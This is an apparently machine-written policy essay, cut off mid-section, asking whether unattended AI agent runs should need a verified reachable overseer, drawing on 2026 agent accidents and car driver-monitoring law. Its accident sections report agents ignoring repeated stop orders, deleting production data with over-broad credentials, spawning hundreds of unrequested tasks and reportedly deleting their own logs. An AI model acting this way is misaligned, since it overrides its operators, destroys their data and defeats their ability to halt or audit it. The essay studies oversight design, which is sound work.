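# Should Autonomous AI Work Require a Verified Reachable Overseer Before It Starts?

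## What the rule would require, and how AI agents are supervised now

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. The best-known agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software. A person gives the agent an instruction, and the agent takes a series of actions until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is told to halt. In 2026 some of these series lasted hours or days, and for much of that time nobody followed the actions as they happened. Such a stretch of work is called an unattended run.

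The proposed rule would require an AI agent to refuse or limit a long unattended task unless a competent person has confirmed, before it starts, that messages will get through and that they can stop the work. This person, the overseer, is responsible for the run and has the authority and knowledge to correct or stop it. Railways and hospitals have used versions of this idea for decades.

For example, a developer might tell an agent at 11 p.m. to move a company's billing program from an old database to a new one, give it the passwords for both, and go to bed. Without the rule, the agent would start at once, rewriting code, running tests and copying data. At about 3 a.m., it might reach a table of old invoices that doesn't fit the new format. The developer would not find out until morning whether the agent had stopped, losing the rest of the night, or had chosen a solution itself, possibly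 one that deleted the invoices.

Under the rule, the software would classify the job as long, unattended and capable of destroying data, and would ask the developer to confirm being available. The developer, about to fall asleep, names a colleague in another time zone who maintains the billing program. The colleague responds, tests the halt command, and lets the agent resume after seeing it stop. The software asks the colleague to confirm being available twice more during the night. When the agent finds the invoices, it sends an alert and waits twenty minutes. If nobody answers, it leaves the invoices alone, continues with the steps that it can undo, and reports the problem in the morning.

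Real overnight runs are more like the first version than the second. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. Agents gave every approval. One acted as manager, approving each plan, handing the work to a new agent, and merging the result into the program after two other agents had reviewed it.

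### The rule in five parts

Written out, the rule consists of:

1. a trigger, which fixes the tasks that the rule covers, by the expected length of the run, the agent's permissions and the damage that it could do;
2. a start check, a test before the run begins that an overseer is reachable;
3. vigilance checks, repeated tests during the run that the overseer is still present and alert;
4. a response deadline, the longest time that the agent waits for an answer to an alert;
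5. a fallback, which is what the agent does by default when no answer comes.

The length of a run is an easy trigger to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described asking Claude Code about a stray scrollbar, leaving the desk for a few minutes, and returning to find the agent opening browser windows on the machine, which nobody had told it to do. No harm came of it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described 1,000 Anthropic agents that worked for 28.7 hours on a mathematical proof. Each ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access, where a mistake could do little harm beyond the proof itself. A rule that applied only to runs longer than an hour would cover these sandboxed agents but not the one on Willison's own computer.

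Practitioners tend to decide which tasks an agent can do unattended based on the consequences. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe, who would let an agent scan LinkedIn messages or track the news overnight but was not sure about letting it answer customer feedback.

The deadline, too, depends on the damage in question. Harm time is the time from an agent's first wrong action to damage that nobody can undo. Response time is the time from an alert to effective action by the overseer, including the time needed to understand the situation. Some time also passes before anything raises an alert at all. The overseer can prevent the damage only if

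detection delay + response time < harm time.

If the agent deletes the invoices at 3:00 and a nightly job overwrites the last backup at 4:00, the harm time is 60 minutes. If a failed test raises the alarm at 3:20 and the colleague needs 25 minutes to open a laptop, read the log and restore the table, the colleague finishes with 15 minutes to spare. A wrong email to a customer has a harm time of practically zero, because even an overseer who responds immediately can't recall it.

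If the start check fails, the strong form of the rule requires the agent to refuse to start, while the weak form lets it start with fewer permissions, a shorter time limit, or only reversible steps. Under the weak form, the billing agent might work all night on a copy of the database and leave the live one for the morning. The strong form is simple to enforce and audit, but it also blocks work that could not have hurt anyone. The weak form would have allowed most of the overnight work in Blahunka's case, since a developer can undo a merge. The agent would have had to hold back only steps such as releasing the app to customers.

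The weak form has its own difficulty because someone or something must sort the actions correctly. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists, and the command looks the same either way. Many small changes, each reversible, can also add up to a state that nobody knows how to undo.

### What makes an overseer reachable

An overseer is reachable if they can receive the agent's message, reply within a set time and make the reply take effect. Someone who meets only two of these conditions may be unable to help.

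First, the overseer must be reachable through a channel that works at the hour they are needed. Being nearby is not enough. Willison was about a room away from the machine, but the agent had sent no message, so Willison had no reason to look.

The overseer must also be competent for the particular task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which a classifier rated how well each user understood the task. The ratings ignored job titles, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner. When sessions ran into trouble, novices still reached at least partial success in 60% of them, compared with about 80% for users at the intermediate level and above. This is a reason to require a working grasp of the task but not expertise, since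 experts did about as well as intermediate users. However, these users were at their keyboards, and an overseer who checks a phone at three in the morning would have less information to work with.

Finally, the rule would require a stop channel, the means by which an order to halt reaches the agent and takes effect. A chat window is a weak stop channel if the agent can keep working despite the message. Goldman reported that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had to run to the computer while an agent emptied an inbox.

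Requiring an available overseer differs from requiring approval for each action, the safeguard that most users of coding agents know. With approval, the agent proposes a command and waits until a person agrees. This works even when an action would cause harm immediately, but after fifty harmless requests the person may agree without reading, and work stops when they go to sleep. With an available overseer, the agent acts freely and the person steps in afterwards. This suits long runs, but it works only if something alerts the overseer while there is still enough time to intervene. Overnight runs may need both, with approval for the few irreversible actions and an available overseer for the rest.

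### How people supervise agents now

The most detailed public account of how AI agents are supervised is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and on the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. On the API, the researchers could see only single actions, and they sampled 998,481 of them at random. Claude made the study's judgements, such as whether an action was risky, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the material themselves.

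Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, stops with a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. In a sample of 500,000 turns, 500 would exceed it. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic inferred that better models were not the only cause and that users were also learning to trust the tool with more.

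Claude Code requires approval for each action unless the user turns that off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in, and it concluded that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

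That is close to the principle behind the rule, and the explanation is plausible for someone at a desk, although experienced users may instead be setting harder tasks that go wrong more often. It does not apply to unattended overnight runs, because someone has to be watching the screen to interrupt. The agent's own pauses are more relevant to those runs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In an unattended run, the agent has to wait hours for an answer to each of those questions or guess.

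Anthropic also advised against laws that prescribe a particular form of involvement, such as human approval of every action. It preferred to consider whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. A reachability rule has much the same focus, but a start check with a fixed script could become the kind of empty formality Anthropic was warning about.

Of actions taken through the API, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The low share of irreversible actions is the best argument that most agent work does not need the rule. But that share is an average over single actions. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would include about four irreversible ones, although in practice they will cluster in some kinds of work and be absent from others. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. The researchers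 could not see how single actions combined into longer sequences, and they could not always tell real transactions from tests. All the data come from one company's models, in a period that ended in early 2026.

Later data suggest that use is heavier but varies widely between users. Anthropic's expertise study found that one prompt set off around 10 actions on average and occasionally more than 100, and that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. The study excluded non-interactive use, which probably includes many unattended runs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined Codex and found that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. During the week,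 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while roughly two thirds of users outside the company never ran two at once.

These totals add up parallel agents, so they do not show how long any single run lasted. They still matter for what an overseer can manage, because a person with five agents at work is not following any of them closely. Johnston and colleagues also estimated that the share of individual users who gave an agent at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Those estimates came from a model, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) treats them as directional rather than exact.

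### The longest runs

Averages don't show the very long runs that the rule is meant for. In November 2026, a developer writing as rulestack reported in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* that a single prompt had kept Claude Code working for 23 hours. That was about 30 times the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns in January.

The laboratories have gone further. In September Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written over 11 days. People's mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon. The same month OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That run used 10,000 agents and took 88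 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

The 1,000 agents that Martin described were repeating the Fermat proof, this time with no researcher steering them. Besides the sandboxes, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. These automatic controls are a serious alternative to a reachable person. They resemble an extreme version of the rule's weak form, since the agents could run for a day because they had access to so little. This approach suits a proof, which needs nothing from the outside world and has an answer that a computer can check. The billing migration, however, needs live data and passwords, and a passing test does not prove that every invoice was preserved.

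Commercial tools encourage agents to keep working. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends a setting for "long unattended runs" and supplies wording that developers can add to stop the agent from ending its work too early. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani lists features of Claude Code and Codex that run work in the background or on a schedule, and describes an arrangement in which people step in only when something fails. This works only if someone learns of the failure and can act on it.

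Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Silas Alberti of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, expects that within a year or two, agents will find a problem unprompted and then send a person the fix in 90% of sessions. Devin can already watch a company's chat channel and take up an issue without a request. No developer starts such a session, so there is no obvious moment to check that an overseer is reachable. The check would have to apply to the agent's standing permission to work, and somebody would have to renew it whenever the person on duty changed.

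## What a reachable person could have stopped in recent agent accidents

Accidents in 2026 give some idea of how much harm a reachable overseer could prevent. The damage took nine seconds in one case and built up overnight in another. In several cases, an overseer was probably reachable, but nothing alerted them in time.

### The inbox that Summer Yue could not save

The OpenClaw accident of February 2026 is unusual because the overseer was present and trying to intervene. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work around the clock, to her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older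 part of a conversation with a shorter summary. The instruction to wait was lost, and the agent began deleting.

Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept going, and its commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted it, and ended the process. The evidence is Yue's own account and the screenshot. The figure of "hundreds" of lost emails in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is uncertain because it comes from an AI-generated summary. The emails may also have been recoverable, since the commands mention the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days.

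Yue met two of the three conditions for being reachable. She knew what was happening and replied within minutes, but her replies had no effect. She would have passed a start check that tested only whether messages got through.

Even a test of the halt command, as in the billing example, could mislead if the agent is idle, because some software holds new messages until the agent finishes its current series of commands. Yue did not say whether the agent never received her orders or received them and continued. A safer test covers both possibilities by having the overseer halt the agent in the middle of real work, with a command that ends the process instead of adding a message to the conversation.

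Compaction is also a problem for the proposed rule. If the duty to check for an overseer exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent can lose it during compaction, as happened with Yue's instruction. The risk is greatest in long runs, which need compaction more often.

### Damage done in seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), its founder, Jer Crane, described how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

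According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the product for testing, when it used an access token with far broader permissions than the job required. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes the agent's later explanation that it was trying to fix a credential mismatch and should have asked first. Such an explanation is weak evidence of the cause because a language model writes it afterwards and may produce a merely plausible story.

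The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, when someone competent was probably at work, so a start check would very likely have succeeded and changed nothing. Nobody can notice a command, understand it and halt the agent in nine seconds. Halting it later would not have helped, because a single command had done the damage. The outage lasted 30 hours and cut car rental companies off from their bookings. People were useful in repairing the damage. Railway helped recover the data two days later.

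Requiring approval before the deletion could have prevented it, but only if the software enforced the requirement. Crane said the agent already had instructions not to take destructive steps without permission. A token that did not work on the live database would have been a simpler safeguard.

A similar accident in September is much less certain. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only evidence is the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second. Unlike the PocketOS deletion, this damage built up over time, so a person at the screen who stopped the agent after one minute would have saved about 20,000 files. Even then, the program would have been unlikely to run with more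 than half of its files missing.

As far as the published accounts show, neither deletion came at the end of a long run, so a rule that covered only runs of several hours might not have applied to either.

### Damage done over hours

The best-sourced expensive accident comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant. Churchill (2026) retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed financial company had an agent that resolved anomalies in its accounting ledger and could read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the value instead of stopping. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive requests to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

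The agent cost at least $800 a minute. An overseer who stopped it after 25 minutes could have saved up to $29,000, but might have been too late for some of the transactions. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents unattended, argues for a limit that the software checks before every paid request. At this agent's pace, a limit of 200 requests would have halted it in less than a minute, before most people could have opened a laptop.

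InfoQ (2026) traced another runaway cloud bill, known as the DN42 incident, to a single credential that let an agent start servers with no restrictions or spending limit. InfoQ recommends alerts that go out as soon as an agent starts a new server, because budget controls take effect only when the invoice arrives.

A slower accident, an overnight Codex run, comes closest to the situation the rule is meant for. In *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum described regularly giving the agent well-defined work in the evening. One night it used more than 80% of the user's weekly allowance and about $700 in extra credits, and produced almost nothing useful. According to the agent's own review, it was repairing a scanning program while using the same program to decide which files the task covered. Each repair changed the list, which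 grew from 35 file paths to 112, and each change forced the agent to redo its earlier checks. A spending cap stopped the run while the user slept.

A start check would have made a difference here, because the user was about to become unreachable. Under the strong form of the rule, the agent would not have started, and the user would have kept the $700. But the agent would also have refused on all the other evenings, when the arrangement apparently worked. An awake overseer would have had hours to act, but only if they understood the task well enough to see that the agent was going in circles, since each step probably looked like progress.

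The largest reported loss comes from the weakest source, an article on a small news site. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, Cross (2026) described a Codex run of July 10, 2026. A user had asked the agent to check a product's interface, and it created 826 further tasks that spread into security, audits and release work. Cross put the cost at an estimated $78,000 and reported that the user had set no spending limits or alerts. The article does not give the length of the run, so an overseer might have had minutes or days to step in. It also reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs. If so, an overseer who arrived late would have struggled to work out what had happened, let alone what to undo.

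In these slower accidents, much of the harm came from repetition. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warned that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen it with further actions based on it. An overseer who is too late to stop the first action can still prevent later ones by ordering the agent to halt.

### Comparing harm time with response time

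The table below compares the accidents for which the sources give at least a rough duration. It assumes that an alert goes out as soon as the damage begins, and that a person at the screen then stops the agent in one minute. For a person on call (away from the work but obliged to answer), it assumes 25 minutes, the time the colleague needed in the billing example. Where the damage built up gradually, the percentages assume a steady pace.

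| Accident | Time the damage took | Person at the screen | Person on call | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds | Too late | Too late | Founder's account |
| Project files | 103 seconds | Prevents about 40% | Too late | Reddit post, since deleted |
| Yue's inbox | At least 3 minutes | Prevents most, if the halt command works | Probably too late | Yue's account and screenshot |
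| Accounting agent | Under 1 hour | Prevents up to 98% | Prevents up to 58% | Mandiant's report |
| Overnight Codex run | One night | Prevents nearly all | Prevents nearly all | User's account |

The earlier condition, that the harm must be slower than the response, gives a rule of thumb here: an overseer on call can help only with damage that takes the better part of an hour or longer. For damage that builds up steadily, the share that the overseer prevents is

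1 − (detection delay + response time) / time the damage takes,

or nothing at all if the result is negative.

The assumption of an immediate alert is generous, and in practice the detection delay often matters more than the response time. Suppose an overnight run wastes money steadily for eight hours, an alert goes out after four hours, and the overseer needs 25 minutes to act. The overseer would then prevent about 45% of the loss. Cutting the response time to five minutes would raise that share by about four percentage points, whereas sending the alert after one hour would raise it by about 38.

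None of the accounts mentions an agent that asked for help before doing the damage, which seriously limits what a rule focused on reachability could have prevented. The people responsible for the accounting agent may have had their phones within reach the whole time. A check at the start would have confirmed this, but the bill would have been just as large unless something had set off an alert.

Ordinary software can count many of the warning signs. The accounting agent made thousands of requests, the overnight run's list of files more than tripled, and the interface check turned into 826 tasks. An alert based on such counts does not depend on the agent recognising its own mistake, although a low threshold would also wake people for large jobs that were going well. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI paused access to a long-running internal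 model after it took unwanted actions, then added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, which assumes that a user is available.

### Accidents that make the news and rescues that don't

The table excludes one widely reported accident because the evidence suggests that no AI was involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* spread the story, while noting that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found that a person had deleted the season and a backup had failed, with no AI involved.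 The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the accident is reported, but findings it publicly stands behind are better evidence than unnamed sources.

The other accounts also need some caution, because most come from the person who suffered the loss, who often has a reason to blame the tool. Crane's post, for instance, accused two suppliers of systemic failures. Railway's part in the recovery supports the claim that the deletion happened, but it does not show how much of the fault lay with the agent, the token or the way the backups were stored.

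News reports of accidents understate what overseers achieve, because an agent that wipes a database makes the news, while one that someone stops just beforehand usually does not. In the Anthropic figures cited earlier, experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns. Many of those interruptions were probably minor corrections, but some may have prevented real damage, and nobody has published a count of those that did. The news may also make agents seem to do damage faster than they usually do, because damage done in nine seconds is more newsworthy than credits wasted slowly overnight.

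The same accidents are also weak evidence of how often long runs go wrong. By May 2026, 70.2% of the individual Codex users in an OpenAI sample had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than an hour. With that much use, a handful of accidents could mean that serious failures are rare, or that most companies don't disclose them.

Companies that run agents could find out how often a reachable overseer prevents an accident. Their logs could show when someone halted a run, what the agent was about to do and how long the person took to respond. Researchers could use those records to compare runs that had a reachable overseer with similar runs that did not, counting the accidents prevented as well as those that happened.

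## The check before the start: how cars confirm that a driver is available

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the closest thing in existing law to a start check. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway in place of the driver. Because the system may need to hand back control at short notice, it has to confirm that a driver is available before it takes over. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited the system to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

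The EU's distraction warning, compulsory in all new cars since 7 July 2026, also monitors the driver, but it never stops anyone from driving.

### What the car checks before it takes over

Automated lane keeping is off whenever the driver starts the engine. The driver has to switch it on deliberately, and it becomes active only if:

- the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt;
- the driver is available to take over;
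- the road is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic;
- the weather and the road are within the system's limits;
- the system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects safety;
- the recorder that logs handovers between car and driver is working.

Most of these conditions concern the machine and its surroundings rather than the driver. If any of them stops being true during the drive, the car must normally ask the driver to take over immediately. An agent's start check could likewise cover more than the overseer, such as whether a recent backup exists.

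A driver counts as available only if they have given at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movement, and use of a control that only the driver can operate. The car must treat the driver as unavailable if it does not detect two such signs, or if the camera fails and it can no longer look for them.

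A driver watching a film on the car's display can be available without being attentive. An attentive driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has their head turned towards the driving task. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must switch the film off. Taking hold of the wheel completes the handover only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, although the driver can always override the system by steering. Similarly, an overseer who taps "OK" on a phone has shown only that they are available. To make a sound decision about the agent, they also need to have looked at what it is doing.

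### From the warning to the automatic stop

The regulation sets a time for each step when the driver seems to be unavailable:

| What happens | What the car must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| The driver leaves the seat | Ask the driver to take over | After more than 1 second |
| The driver gives fewer than two signs of availability in 30 seconds | Give a distinctive warning | Immediately |
| The driver does not react to the warning | Ask the driver to take over | Within 15 seconds of the warning |
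| The driver does not react to the request | Make the request more urgent, with a vibration or jolt | Within 4 seconds of the request |
| The driver still does not react | Begin an automatic stop | No sooner than 10 seconds after the request |

During the automatic stop, the car should normally slow by no more than 4 metres per second every second, so stopping from 130 km/h takes at least 9 seconds and about 160 metres. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after giving two signs of availability. If the car uses the full 30 and 15 seconds, then waits the minimum 10 seconds before braking, it stops about 64 seconds after the driver fell asleep. If it holds 130 km/h until braking begins, it travels a little over 2 kilometres in that time. This is tolerable only because the car can drive itself safely for that minute.

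Once the car has stopped, it must not move again until the driver acts, and the system stays off until the next engine start. A missed request therefore leads to a new start check. The same would make sense for an agent, because if an overseer misses an alert at 3 a.m., the original check is no longer reliable.

The regulation also distinguishes events the car can foresee, such as a motorway exit, from events it cannot, such as a load falling from a truck. For a foreseeable event, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. An agent could treat irreversible steps the same way. If the billing agent plans to switch customers to the new database at 4:00, waits 20 minutes for answers and needs 5 minutes to halt cleanly, it should ask no later than 3:35.

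The regulation requires the car to handle dangers that are too fast for the driver. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. The deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds, was also too fast for a human overseer to stop.

### A warning that leaves the driver in charge

In an ordinary new car, the distraction warning system monitors the person while they drive. *New cars* (2026), from the French government site Service-Public, describes a camera behind the steering wheel that follows the driver. The camera tracks gaze and head position, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026).

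The exact limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). The system measures how long the driver looks at a zone that begins 30 degrees below eye level. The zone usually includes the driver's lap, where a phone might be, but it leaves out the windscreen, the windows and a margin of 10 degrees around them. The car must warn the driver after:

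- 6 seconds of looking down at 20 km/h or more;
- 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more.

Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds in conditions that make the measurement harder. In 3.5 seconds, a car covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. The warning combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and it may grow stronger until the driver looks up. The system need not warn a driver who stares out of a side window, or who watches the road while thinking about something else.

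The warning is a vigilance check that the driver can switch off, but it comes back on each time the car starts. It cannot serve as a start check because it is not required to work below 20 km/h and may take up to a minute of driving to calibrate.

There are good reasons why it does not also stop the car. Only the driver can steer, so a forced stop after a false alarm could itself cause a crash. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../...* (2023) says that the technology was still immature and that any system that interprets human behaviour will be uncertain. The Commission therefore chose requirements that manufacturers could meet, and limited them to long periods of looking away. It plans stricter requirements by July 2027, which may cover repeated short glances and mental distraction.

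An overseer check that only warns would be similarly easy to introduce. It would tell the developer that nobody had confirmed being available overnight, then start the job anyway. This makes sense where the check is unreliable or the possible damage is small. But the strongest argument against blocking a car, that it cannot wait safely in moving traffic, does not apply to agents, which can usually wait at the start without endangering anyone.

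### Rules outside the EU

In March 2026 UN delegates voted 35 to none to adopt a regulation on distraction warnings based on the EU's text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers driver assistance, in which the car helps to steer and brake but the driver always remains responsible. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, allows only automated systems to let the driver disengage from driving. The German motoring club ADAC describes driver monitoring as a core part of the regulation. An earlier rule limited hands-free driving to 15 seconds, but drivers could fool the steering-wheel sensors in many cars.

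China and the United States do not belong to the UN agreement behind these regulations. In September 2025 China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard for driver assistance that included driver monitoring. The United States had no such federal standard at the time, and carmakers designed their own monitoring. Both countries support the UN's new rules for fully automated driving, as ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, but those rules do not cover driver assistance.

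The new automated-driving regulation may also narrow the reach of Regulation 157, since a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exclude lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation. The new regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

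### Forecasts and measurements

Regulation 157 shows that lawmakers can write a start check with exact limits. There is much less evidence that monitoring drivers prevents crashes.

The Commission has estimated that distraction causes between 10% and 30% of crashes in Europe. It also cites a 2009 American estimate that distraction may contribute to 16% of fatal collisions and 22% of all collisions. It believes these figures are probably too low, because distraction is hard to establish after a crash. The figures don't measure how many of these crashes a warning would prevent.

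An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that distraction causes 20% of crashes, that half of those involve a long look down, and that the warning prevents a quarter of that half. If every car had the system, there would be 2.5% fewer crashes. If one car in ten had it, the reduction would be 0.25%, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between years.

The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), which announced the July mandate, describes what the Commission hopes to achieve. Neither it nor the 2023 regulation reports a measured change in crashes or in how long drivers look away. It is early for such results because the requirement has applied to new models only since July 2024 and to all new cars for only five months.

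Little is known about false alarms either. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise them but sets no maximum rate. *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction* (Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Commission, found little systematic research on whether these systems are valid and reliable, and no agreement on when a driver counts as distracted. Some of the literature supported a limit of 2 seconds, but manufacturers were still struggling to make their systems accurate at longer limits. The Commission therefore chose 3.5 and 6 seconds partly because the cameras were not accurate enough for a shorter limit.

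The official spot check needs only one test driver. Unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise, that driver has no beard and wears no glasses, hat or mask. Manufacturers must supply their own evidence that the system works for a wider range of people. Laxton and colleagues had concluded that they could not yet propose an official test covering a broad enough population.

Testers found the warning beeps annoying, according to n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026), though that does not show how many of the warnings were wrong. Since 2026, tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety organisation, have focused on reliability and user acceptance, according to its *On-road driving*. The organisation also gives credit to cars that can stop safely if the driver becomes unresponsive.

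A company that introduces a start check for agents could avoid this gap in the evidence. For the first month, it could run the check without blocking any work and phone each overseer the check records as unreachable. If most of them answer, the check is detecting badly configured phones or overlooked messages, and the company should fix the check before using it to block work.

### A start check for an agent, step by step

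Applied to the overnight billing job, the design of Regulation 157 leads to a check like this:

1. The software holds back the passwords for the live database and asks the person who will be responsible during the night. In the example, this is the colleague in another time zone, not the developer. A car can leave the question of competence to the driving licence. Overseers of agents have no licence, so the company needs a list of people who know the billing program and have the authority to stop work on it.

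2. The request goes to the colleague's phone by the same route that an alert at 3 a.m. would take, and the reply comes back the same way. A reply typed into a chat window on a laptop would prove only that the laptop was working.

3. The colleague gives two signs of availability. One is a confirmation of the hours that they will cover. The other is the answer to a short question about the job, such as where the latest backup is. A tap on the screen shows that somebody has the phone, while a correct answer suggests that this person has read the plan.

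4. The software checks how old the reply is. In Regulation 157, signs of availability last for 30 seconds, three times the minimum wait before an automatic stop. By the same ratio, a 20-minute response deadline would allow a reply up to an hour old. Nobody has tested that ratio for agents, but it gives a starting point. If the developer postpones the job until after midnight, the software asks again.

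5. The agent begins work on a copy of the database, and the colleague halts it from the phone in the middle of a task. The software measures how long the halt takes and confirms that any other agents that this one started have also stopped. Regulation 157 requires an off control that the driver can always see, but not a trial of it before each drive. Summer Yue's three ignored orders to stop are a good reason to be stricter with agents.

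6. If every step succeeds, the colleague lets the agent resume and the software releases the passwords. It also records who replied, when, and how long the halt took.

If a step fails, the software withholds the passwords. The job then ends if the company applies the strong form of the rule, or continues on the copy if it applies the weak form.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A car can monitor its driver constantly because the driver sits in front of a camera and does not have to respond. A remote overseer usually has to stop what they are doing and answer. At the car's rate of one check every 30 seconds, an eight-hour night would require 960 replies. The check before an agent starts therefore has to cover a much longer period with much less evidence, and a reply at 11 p.m. does little to show who will answer at 3 a.m.

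Sleep also poses a different problem for overseers than for drivers. A sleeping driver is unavailable because they may have to take over within seconds. An overseer with 20 minutes to respond could be asleep and still be reachable if the alert wakes them. A reply sent while they are awake does not show that it will. If the overseer plans to sleep, the check should at least confirm that the alert will sound when their phone is set to silent.

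An overseer has a longer deadline than a driver, but also has more to work out. A driver who looks up can see the road and already knows how to drive on it, while an overseer has to work out what an agent has done over several hours, perhaps from a small screen. The driver also has a strong personal reason to respond, because they are in the car that might crash, whereas the colleague may have little to lose if the billing data disappears.

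The most serious difference is that Regulation 157 makes a car's manufacturer list in advance the types of situation in which the car must hand back control, and agents have no comparable list. The car has to recognise every such situation, and an approval authority assesses the system. A company could write a simple list for an agent as part of the start check. For the billing job, it might require an alert before any deletion, after 200 failed attempts to convert a record, or when the two databases no longer hold the same number of invoices. The colleague would then know, before accepting the job, what might wake them.

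## Checks during the run: dead-man controls on trains and ships

A start check goes stale because the overseer may fall ill or asleep during the hours that follow it.

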